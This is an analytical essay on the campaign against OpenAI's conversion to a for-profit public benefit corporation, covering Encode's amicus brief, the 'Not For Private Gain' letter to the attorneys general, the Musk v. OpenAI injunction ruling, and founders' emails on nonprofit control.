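# The "Not For Private Gain" letter and the campaign against OpenAI's conversion

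## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and Encode's December 2024 court brief

In the April 2025 open letter "Not For Private Gain," the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, other experts and ten former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep OpenAI under the control of the charity that started it. Four months earlier Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, had made much the same request to a federal court. Both documents depend on the claim that OpenAI's leaders are legally obliged to follow its charitable purpose, even if doing so makes it harder to raise money.

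### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, incorporated in Delaware. It had no products and relied on donations. OpenAI (2024) put the cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit.

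The Charter also contains an unusual promise, the stop-and-assist commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. They created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors, and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. OpenAI (2019) announced that investors and employees had to sign agreements that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

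OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If that stake produced $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the $500 million above the cap. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in that first round, and later investors had different caps.

In a post dated 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed to replace this arrangement. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public benefit. It would issue ordinary shares and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold some of the shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted conventional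 equity at the scale of capital it now needed. The nonprofit would probably have become very rich, but according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it would no longer have overseen the business.

### What the directors of a charity and of a PBC owe

A state's attorney general supervises charities on behalf of the public and is mainly responsible for holding directors to a charity's purpose, since a charity has no shareholders who could sue them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both oversee OpenAI, because it is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California.

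The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that because a charitable corporation exists for a limited charitable purpose, the directors who control it owe "a special duty to advance its charitable goals" and must protect its assets. They may earn money only to further that purpose.

A PBC's directors have a looser task. Under section 365 of title 8 of the Delaware Code, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate. The public benefit provisions do not give directors a duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the benefit. Under the section's safe harbor, a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no one of ordinary, sound judgment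 would approve it. Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

A Delaware court first ruled on these duties in July 2026. A PBC's directors had approved a financing that could raise the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the claims. It held that PBC directors who sell control cannot aim only for the best value for stockholders, as directors of an ordinary company must, and it applied the safe harbor. So a PBC's board has real freedom to put its mission ahead of the share price, but the law does little to require it.

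### Encode's brief

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, later founded a rival company, xAI, and sued OpenAI in August 2024. Later that year he asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps things as they are until trial. Of the motion's four requests, two concerned antitrust law, one concerned self-dealing by OpenAI's directors, and one was to stop the conversion to a for-profit enterprise.

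In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California laid out the legal test for a preliminary injunction. A plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of fairness between the two sides favors an injunction, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

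Encode filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) on 27 December, the date on OpenAI's post. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Encode supported only the request to stop the restructuring and addressed only the public interest. It took no side on whether OpenAI had deceived Musk or put unfair competitive pressure on xAI. This was a sensible choice for a group with no stake in a dispute between competitors, though it meant that the brief could help only if Musk met the rest of the test.

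Encode described itself as a network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. It works on deepfakes, children's online safety, algorithmic weapons and the longer-term risks of AI. It had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to guard against catastrophic risks. Musk's side consented to the filing of the brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Law360 lists a formal opposition from Microsoft among the case filings.

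Encode's argument starts from the premise that the safety of advanced AI is a matter of public interest. In support, Encode cited the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed alongside many researchers. It also cited polling, including a 2023 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. It also pointed to harms that matter even to people who doubt the extinction risk, such as disinformation and lost jobs. Few people would dispute the premise, but it is harder to show that the restructuring would make AI less safe.

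Encode noted that OpenAI had told the Internal Revenue Service that its mission was to build AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate [a] financial return". OpenAI had also told the public that each of the nonprofit's directors must advance that mission. Encode cited *Oberly* to show that Delaware law also imposed this duty. Under the plan, Encode argued, control would pass from a board that must pursue the mission to one that must "balance" it against stockholders' financial interests, and OpenAI's duty to humanity "would evaporate".

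That is broadly right about the business, which is what matters for AI safety, but the nonprofit would have survived. Its directors would have kept their charitable duty, though they would have exercised it as shareholders and grant-makers, without control of the laboratory. Encode also described the balance as one between public benefit and stockholders, but the statute includes the people the company affects as well. Their inclusion softens the contrast a little, though it gives them no right to sue.

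Encode next asked how a for-profit company that has to seek a return for its investors could legally "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival. It noted that OpenAI had not explained how it would keep this commitment. But Encode overstated the legal obstacle. OpenAI planned to make its mission the PBC's stated public benefit, and under the reading the Delaware court adopted in 2026, an informed and disinterested board could probably defend a decision to help a safer competitor.

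A stronger argument is that the directors of a PBC would face pressure from investors who had bought ordinary shares without agreeing to put the Charter first, and no member of the public could hold the board to the Charter's promise to stop competing. It is also uncertain how firmly that promise bound the nonprofit, since the Charter leaves open when it applies and what it requires. OpenAI's more recent statements are vaguer still. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further, but he does not repeat the promise.

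Another safeguard was the board's power to cancel equity. In an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI itself had published two weeks before the brief, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety", meaning the stakes held by investors and employees. A board with that power can stop a dangerous project without worrying about what it owes to shareholders, and Encode argued that no such power could survive the restructuring. A text message is weak evidence of what a company's contracts provide, but this one is consistent with the documents investors had been signing since 2019. An investor who wants conventional equity is presumably asking, among other things, that nobody be able to cancel it.

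Encode's last argument was that the nonprofit's control of every company in the OpenAI group was "priceless". It treated that control as a charitable asset in its own right, separate from any claim on profits. OpenAI's answer, in effect, was that the nonprofit would receive shares at a fair valuation. Encode replied that OpenAI had warned investors it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and that Altman had said AGI would "get built exactly once". If both statements were true, Encode argued, no sum of money could make up for losing a say in how AGI is built.

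This argument depends on OpenAI's predictions about AGI. Someone who expects AGI to arrive gradually, from several companies, can put a price on control of one of them, as buyers of companies routinely do. Encode cited no case holding that a charity may not sell such an asset at any price, and courts do not usually treat a chief executive's forecasts as facts. But the argument is awkward for OpenAI, because rebutting it would require the company to say that its technology matters less than it says elsewhere.

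Hinton, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics that autumn, did not sign the brief but backed it in a statement that Encode (2024) released two days later. He said OpenAI had made safety promises and had received "numerous tax and other benefits from its non-profit status", and that letting it abandon all that when it became inconvenient would send a very bad message to others in the field. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the same release that the nonprofit's board was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk. The brief did not make Hinton's point about taxes, but the judge turned out to care about a similar issue.

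### The order of March 2025

The judge accepted Encode's brief in an order separate from her ruling on the injunction, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. A follow-up post, *Ex OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, notes that she later rejected a brief from former OpenAI employees because she did not find it helpful. There is no sign that Encode's brief influenced her decision to refuse the injunction on 4 March 2025, and her sixteen-page order does not name Encode.

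The judge denied the antitrust and self-dealing requests for lack of evidence or of standing, the right to bring a claim. The request to stop the conversion was harder to decide. Musk argued that donations of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust, which is property that by law must be used only for the charitable purpose for which it was given. No contract or gift document set out such terms. Musk had only emails with the other founders and later social media posts, and OpenAI had emails suggesting that he too had considered a for-profit. The judge called the emails "highly suggestive" but thought the likelihood of success was "a toss-up", which did not meet the high burden for a preliminary injunction.

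Courts in that part of the country may let a strong showing on one part of the test make up for a weaker one on another. The judge leaned towards Musk on the other three parts, but only conditionally. She wrote that if a trust existed, preventing or remedying its breach would be in the public interest. She looked at OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which state that the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person" (the April letter's title echoes the phrase) and that its technology will benefit the public. She accepted that an injunction would benefit the public to the extent that a transfer to a for-profit structure put those aims at risk.

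The judge said that if a trust existed, fairness would favor Musk as well, because Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes significant and irreparable harm. She was referring to the tax deductions that donors take, a point close to Hinton's complaint. In a footnote, however, she said that Musk's own $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI's assets, made that February, undermined the claim of irreparable harm.

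Commentators disagreed about how much to read into this. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quotes the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest, who took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. The Forum analysis reads her more narrowly, as working through the required test without signaling a view on the conversion, because she called the remaining factors "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". The narrow reading fits the text better, since every favorable passage except the sentence about the public's money is conditional. A donor's wishes may also carry little legal weight. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, that without a contract "a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice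 to convert".

The narrow reading is awkward for Encode, whose brief concerned the public interest. The judge made the public interest depend on what Musk and the other founders had agreed, which the brief did not discuss. The duty that Encode relied on comes from the nonprofit's own purpose and would exist even if Musk had never donated, so a donor's lawsuit was poorly suited to enforcing it.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told the court in a brief of her own that she was reviewing the restructuring, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on 2 January. She took no position on Musk's motion but said she would seek an injunction herself if her review showed the need for one. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit and stayed involved as the state's overseer of nonprofits, according to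 *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The judge did offer Musk an early trial, in the fall of 2025, on the conversion claim and possibly the related contract claims, with the rest of the case on hold. She cited the public interest and the harm that an unlawful conversion could do. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. Even the prospect of a trial was awkward for OpenAI because, as Meyer explained, directors who pushed through a conversion that a court later found illegal could be personally liable.

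## The April 2025 letter and its legal argument

After Musk's motion failed, the two attorneys general were the people best placed to enforce the nonprofit's purpose. In April 2025 a coalition of lawyers, researchers and former OpenAI employees sent them both a letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). Its first listed signatories are Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin of Encode; and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

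Three signatories are Nobel laureates: Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The law professors include Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, Anu Bradford and Katharina Pistor of Columbia, and Michael Dorff of UCLA. Ten signatories, counting Hedley, had worked at OpenAI at some point between 2017 and 2024. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio did not sign, although some press reports name him as a signatory.

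### The argument

The coalition's legal case has five steps:

1. OpenAI's articles of incorporation give it a specific purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Building AGI is only a means to that end. In its Charter, OpenAI says it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this outcome.
2. The directors have a special duty to advance that purpose under *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware Supreme Court case that Encode had also cited.
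3. Control of the company is what lets the nonprofit fulfill its purpose. Its board can decide how the company develops and releases AGI without regard to profit, and the attorneys general can hold the board to its duty.
4. Giving up control would pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose. Under *Oberly*, an action that does this is ultra vires, or beyond the corporation's legal powers.
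5. No sale price can repair the damage, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy comparable influence over AGI.

Encode had already called control "priceless" in December, and the coalition added case law. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court said that a charity may use contributions "only for the purposes for which they were received in trust", however much good they might do elsewhere. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court applied the same principle to a corporation that had run a hospital for many years. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues, 2025), a separate request to California's attorney general, explains that the corporation could not spend its assets on medical clinics instead.

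The coalition also cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. According to the coalition, the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. The coalition then asked the attorneys general to imagine a nonprofit dedicated to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project to a for-profit company in 1943 to pay for other good works.

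The California cases apply well to the part of OpenAI's plan under which the nonprofit would work on health care, education and science. If that work falls outside the nonprofit's purpose, its value to the public is no defense. But the cases limit what a charity may do with its assets without requiring it to keep a particular asset. If OpenAI had promised to spend the proceeds on AI safety, *Holt* and *Queen of Angels* would have been much less useful to the coalition, which would have had to rely on its factual claim that money cannot buy similar influence.

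The Hershey case is closer because it was about control, though a Pennsylvania decision isn't binding in Delaware or California. OpenAI's critics have the better case in one respect, because OpenAI's company builds the technology that the nonprofit's purpose is about, whereas the chocolate company only helped to pay for the school that the Hershey trust exists to run.

### The six safeguards and the demands

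Not for Private Gain contains a table of six safeguards, all of which the coalition considered to be in place in April 2025. It then judged what would happen to each under the December 2024 plan:

| Safeguard | Would it survive? | The coalition's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | The PBC's directors would have to consider shareholders' financial interests |
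| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | No | Only shareholders could sue over the PBC's balancing of interests |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Rumored no | Investors had reportedly made their money conditional on removing the cap |
| A majority of the board is independent | Unknown | OpenAI had not said |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | The PBC would presumably own what it built |
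| OpenAI keeps its stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown | OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would honor the Charter |

The loss of an enforceable duty follows from the plan and PBC law. The entries on the profit cap, the board and the stop-and-assist commitment depend on press reports or OpenAI's silence, so they are better seen as questions for OpenAI than as evidence of a breach. The coalition took several of these safeguards from the Charter, OpenAI's 2019 announcement and Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, not from the articles of incorporation. Dropping one of these safeguards would be ultra vires only if it threatened the purpose itself.

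The coalition asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, preserve the safeguards, and put thirteen questions to OpenAI. It wanted to know what had changed since Altman presented most of these safeguards in his testimony as protecting the mission. It also asked whether the board had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, who would own AGI, and whether Microsoft would have rights to it.

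Other demands went beyond preserving the existing safeguards. The coalition wanted the attorneys general to remove any director found to have undermined the integrity of the board's decision. It also wanted a majority of directors to have no personal interest in the for-profit, and the board to have relevant expertise, its own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management. The attorneys general, or an independent body they appointed, would oversee the changes. The coalition argued that the changes were needed because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove those safeguards, a significant admission that legal control by the nonprofit was not enough.

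### The purpose before and after 2020

The coalition quotes OpenAI's purpose from amended articles that OpenAI filed on 23 April 2020, which differs from the purpose in its original certificate of 8 December 2015. The 2020 filing date appears only in the coalition's notes. The original certificate is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's registry of charities. Blackwell and colleagues quote the 2020 version from a court brief by Delaware's attorney general.

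| | December 2015 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose | To provide "funding for research, development and distribution" of AI-related technology | "To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research |
| Sharing the technology | OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | OpenAI "will seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |
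| Safety | No mention | OpenAI may support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" AGI and its benefits |
| Control of a company | No mention | No mention |

Directors must follow the articles now in force, whenever the corporation adopted them, so the amendment does not defeat the coalition's argument about duty. But it weakens any claim that OpenAI's founders made this purpose legally binding. They wrote more narrowly that the nonprofit would pay for work on AI and that the resulting technology would benefit the public.

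OpenAI is in a weak position to make this objection, because it stated in a court filing on 9 April 2025 that it had had "one mission" since December 2015, and gave that mission in the AGI wording (OpenAI, 2025). Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, describes the 2015 nonprofit in the same way. The general aim was indeed old, since OpenAI said in its 2017 registration that its research was meant to move AI forward in whatever way would probably do humanity the most good, but it said this when describing its activities, not its legal purpose.

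A bigger problem for the coalition is that the directors were able to change the purpose that was supposed to bind them, subject to whatever the attorneys general and the courts would allow. Under the bylaws attached to the same registration, the directors were the nonprofit's only members, and the members voted on amendments to the certificate and on any sale of substantially all the nonprofit's assets. Under the certificate, the corporation has no members, but in either case nobody outside the board had a vote.

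The 2015 certificate does contain one obstacle, because it makes the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes it lists. Blackwell and colleagues argue that OpenAI therefore broke the law in 2020 when it applied older assets to a new purpose. They object mainly to the loss of the open-source commitment, which OpenAI dropped shortly after its partnership with Microsoft began. In 2016 OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission", according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

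The law on this point is less strict than the word "irrevocably" suggests. Katz (2005), in *Mission Accountability in Charitable Corporations*, cites a rule under which a charity that is not a charitable trust may use its unrestricted assets for its purposes as they stood either before or after an amendment. If a court followed that rule, the 2020 change would probably be lawful, which would be awkward for the petitioners, who treat the 2020 wording as the product of a breach. If the court agreed with Blackwell and colleagues, the older assets would still be tied to a purpose that includes more about open source and nothing about safety, which would be awkward for the coalition, because it builds its case on the 2020 wording.

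### Whether the purpose requires control

Neither version of the purpose requires the nonprofit to control a company. A grant-maker could carry out the 2015 purpose, which is to provide funding. The 2020 wording helps the coalition more because it uses the word "ensure", and a nonprofit with no say in how anyone builds AGI can ensure little about it.

But the coalition quotes only the opening of the 2020 clause. The rest lists funding research as one way to pursue the purpose, and allows the nonprofit to help distribute the technology's "associated benefits" and support related educational and economic initiatives. OpenAI could argue that this covers grants for schools and hospitals, at least where they involve AI. The coalition's claim that such a foundation would not advance OpenAI's specific purpose is therefore too sweeping.

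Courts in both states read articles of incorporation much as they read contracts. Not for Private Gain explains that Delaware courts apply the plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts will consider such evidence if it supports a meaning the words can reasonably bear. Because OpenAI's articles do not mention control, the coalition needs a court to infer it from "ensure", or to look at what the founders said at the time.

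It would also have to persuade a court to overrule the board. In *Oberly*, just before the passage about the special duty, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that courts cannot "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by those who run charities. The coalition quotes the sentences that follow but not this one.

*Oberly* concerned the Kirby Foundation, which held a large stake in Alleghany, a company whose chairman, Fred Kirby, was also the foundation's president. The stake made up 80% of the foundation's assets. In 1985 the foundation exchanged it for shares in American Express, though all four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock themselves. Delaware's attorney general challenged the deal, but the court found it fundamentally fair and upheld the dismissal of every claim in the case.

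There are good reasons to treat OpenAI differently from the Kirby Foundation, whose general charitable purposes did not depend on owning Alleghany and which was under pressure from federal tax law to sell. Deference to directors also has limits. The coalition cites a footnote in *Oberly* under which a deal that clearly threatens the charitable purpose does not bind the charity, even if disinterested directors approve it. Courts also examine a decision more closely when the directors stand to gain from it, so the coalition's questions about equity for directors matter.

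OpenAI's board could still have argued in court that the mission would fail without more capital, and that a smaller role in a successful company was better than full control of one that had fallen behind. Judges are usually reluctant to overrule strategic decisions of this kind. The coalition made the board's position a little easier to defend by conceding, in a note, that a commercial enterprise could in principle build AGI responsibly. If so, handing AGI to a PBC does not automatically threaten humanity, and the coalition has to show that this plan did. It responds that OpenAI had "committed to holding itself to a higher standard" and had repeatedly benefited from its charitable structure.

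The legal argument was plausible but far from certain to succeed. It was strong enough to help regulators, who could ask for concessions without first winning a lawsuit. Not for Private Gain's *November Update* reports that the attorneys general later required the PBC to write the charitable mission into its certificate.

### OpenAI's reasons and the coalition's answers

OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was still that investors wanted conventional equity. In its 9 April filing, OpenAI added that employees wanted it too, and that every significant competitor could offer it. Some recent investors had insisted on terms that would release them from funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

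The coalition replied that OpenAI had deliberately accepted competitive disadvantages when it chose its structure. Staying ahead serves the mission only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI building AGI before its competitors. The coalition found that hard to believe given OpenAI's record, citing reports that the company had shortened safety testing, failed to give its AGI safety team a promised 20% of its computing power, and pressed departing employees to sign restrictive non-disparagement agreements.

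This list is risky for the coalition to use, because the nonprofit was in control when everything on it happened. The coalition addresses this in a note and says the remedy is to enforce the nonprofit's duty. Blackwell and colleagues went further and wanted the charity's assets moved to independent nonprofits. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back under pressure from staff and investors, which they saw as proof that it could not protect those assets.

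The coalition had a better answer on capital. Investors had said they objected to the unfamiliar profit caps, and OpenAI had not explained why simplifying those required ending nonprofit control. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI separated the two, announcing that it would create the PBC but leave the nonprofit in control. SoftBank, one of its largest investors, was unconcerned. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025) reports that SoftBank's finance chief said "nothing has really changed". Either nonprofit control had never been the obstacle to investment, or SoftBank expected the new form of control to be weak.

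OpenAI had also told the US government that American AI had to stay ahead of China's. The coalition expected OpenAI to defend the restructuring on this ground, and answered that it was not the only American company at the frontier. The coalition argued that if an American victory was essential to the mission, the nonprofit could give its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the government. It added that a company seeking profit might even harm American interests, and cited Nvidia, which was lobbying to loosen limits on its chip sales to China. This is a sound reading of the charitable purpose, but in practice the nonprofit could transfer computers and patents but not people. In November 2023, about 90% of OpenAI's staff had backed Altman's threat to rebuild the company at Microsoft.

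OpenAI said that its plan would create "one of the best resourced non-profits in history". The coalition replied that the nonprofit would only exchange one economic interest for another and would receive nothing identifiable in return for giving up control. The nonprofit could already make grants, and had given away about $10 million in the 2020 fiscal year and $2.6 million in 2023.

Those small sums suggest OpenAI had a point. A claim on future profits above a cap is hard to spend. Blackwell and colleagues, relying on press and analyst accounts, put the nonprofit's share at 2% of profits until Microsoft reached its cap, and said OpenAI did not expect any profit before 2029. Ordinary shares would be easier to sell or borrow against. This is a reason to give the nonprofit shares, but it does not explain why the nonprofit should lose control.

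### OpenAI's letter of 15 May 2025

OpenAI sent its fullest legal reply to California's attorney general ten days after announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. The reply addresses the 9 April petition by Blackwell and colleagues, not the coalition's letter. The petitioners were California foundations, nonprofits and labor leaders, including the San Francisco Foundation, LatinoProsperity and the Asian Law Caucus. According to Lovely, their alliance included more than 50 groups.

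In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers denied that it had breached any charitable trust. They argued that even if all of the nonprofit's assets were in such a trust, those assets were mainly its shares in the capped-profit company, which nobody had diverted to private use. The nonprofit had transferred other assets to that company in 2019, but in return for a stake that an independent valuation had found fair. The lawyers also rejected the claim that private profits endangered the nonprofit's tax exemption. They compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company that makes the Firefox browser.

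The reply is strongest on the remedy, because by then OpenAI had dropped the plan that the petitioners wanted to block. As Lovely points out, though, the petitioners had described that plan accurately when they wrote. The reply is weaker on the assets. The lawyers distinguished three of the petitioners' cases, which involved fraudulent fundraising or transfers to a charity's own members, but did not discuss *Holt* or *Queen of Angels*. They also did not answer the complaint about the 2020 amendment. Instead, they wrote that the nonprofit had "always" existed to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, although that is not the purpose stated in its 2015 certificate.

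The lawyers also suggested that the petitioners' arguments echoed those of competitors, and repeatedly named Musk. The coalition told Lovely that it was independent of the other groups, that it had taken no money from any OpenAI competitor, and that none of its signatories worked for one.

The coalition cared most about the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. If the nonprofit's main charitable asset is its shares, OpenAI only has to show that the nonprofit received a fair price, but that is not enough if control is part of how the nonprofit pursues its purpose. OpenAI now promised that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. However, those directors would still have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the existing company's operating agreement put the mission above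 profit. Whitmer told Lovely that the new arrangement was "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit already had.

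## What the founders intended, and the 2026 trial

OpenAI's articles don't mention control of a company, so the coalition also relied on what the founders had said about their plans. Musk did the same, and his lawsuit brought many of their private emails and notes into the open. This evidence bears on three separate claims:

- The founders feared what would happen if a company built AGI for profit.
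- They meant OpenAI to remain purely a nonprofit, with no company or investors attached.
- They meant the nonprofit to keep control of any company that OpenAI created.

"Not For Private Gain" argues that the founders feared AGI built for profit and wanted the nonprofit to keep control. It does not argue that they wanted a pure nonprofit, and it accepts the 2019 subsidiary as a way to raise capital while keeping the mission first. Proof that a founder wanted a for-profit company therefore weakens the letter's argument only if the nonprofit would not have controlled that company.

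### The coalition's evidence

In the earliest item, an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. He thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", and that the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

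The email shows that Altman did not want Google to build AGI first, but he did not give Google's pursuit of profit as the reason. He was also pitching to a possible donor. The promise of startup-like pay fits the capped-profit company of 2019 at least as well as it fits a lab funded by donations.

OpenAI said in its December 2015 announcement that its research was "free from financial obligations". This is good evidence of what donors and the public heard, though it cannot show what the founders privately meant. Relying on it would also undermine the coalition's defense of the subsidiary OpenAI created in 2019. A company that owes investors up to 100 times their money has financial obligations, so if the announcement was binding, OpenAI broke it by creating that subsidiary.

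The plainest statement about profit that the coalition can cite comes from a public interview in March 2017, when Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". But the founders were discussing a for-profit within four months, so the interview is weak evidence that their plans were settled.

The best evidence on control comes from Brockman. On 11 March 2019, the day OpenAI announced its subsidiary, a user of the discussion site Hacker News asked why it had not become a PBC. Brockman replied that OpenAI had needed to "custom-write" its rules, and he listed a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit". OpenAI later proposed to become a PBC, the form he had been explaining was unsuitable. His answer is weaker evidence of what the founders wanted in 2015, because he was describing a structure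 they designed more than three years later.

Two months after that, Altman said in an interview that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning all the wealth anyone could ever reach. He said it would not be okay for one group of investors to have that. The remark supports the claim that he feared unlimited profit and explains the profit cap, but it does not settle who should run the company.

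The last major item is Altman's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, which stated that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary, that each director had to further the mission, and that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". This is strong evidence of how OpenAI described its structure to lawmakers, who had good reason to rely on that description. But Altman was describing the structure as it was in 2023, and describing it accurately did not amount to promising to keep it forever.

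Emails that OpenAI (2024) published to discredit Musk contain earlier evidence that the founders intended the nonprofit to have control. On 20 November 2015, Altman told Musk that the new nonprofit's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The nonprofit had no company to control yet, but Altman already planned to give its board the final say over dangerous releases.

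### The 2017 plan for a for-profit

OpenAI published that exchange because of Musk's reply. He said the structure did not seem optimal and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary company). OpenAI's summary left out the sentence between those two remarks, in which Musk worried that combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock would muddle people's incentives. He was objecting to a particular pay scheme, but he did question the nonprofit form before the launch.

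By the summer of 2017 the founders were worried about money. Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist and co-founder, wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, about a meeting with Musk. Musk had said that a nonprofit was "def the right one early on" but might not be now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit in 2018 and, at some unknown date, a government project.

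These messages are strong evidence against the claim that the founders meant OpenAI to stay a pure nonprofit, because the founders were writing privately to each other. The messages are weaker evidence about what they intended in 2015, since Musk's words "early on" suggest that the founders meant to run a nonprofit at first and changed their minds when they saw the cost.

The September talks are more damaging to the coalition. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes call notes in which Musk wanted to turn the nonprofit into an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a "B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" to mean roughly what Delaware calls a PBC. Sutskever considered keeping the nonprofit and adding an ordinary company, but disliked the idea because such a company would not be "beholden". He preferred a new entity that was beholden to the mission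 itself. Musk agreed, and said the nonprofit should continue "in some form".

Neither of them suggested that the nonprofit should run the new company. On 13 September Musk emailed a plan for the company's board. His investment round would carry the right to appoint four directors, and the common shareholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Other seats would go to new lead investors and independent directors, and the nonprofit would get none. Two days later, on Musk's instructions, his wealth manager registered a PBC called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

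OpenAI says that the other founders came close to accepting Musk's terms. Under those terms, a PBC would have run the business and the nonprofit would have survived without controlling it, an arrangement much like the plan that the coalition later asked the attorneys general to stop. The founders cannot have thought in September 2017 that their mission required nonprofit control.

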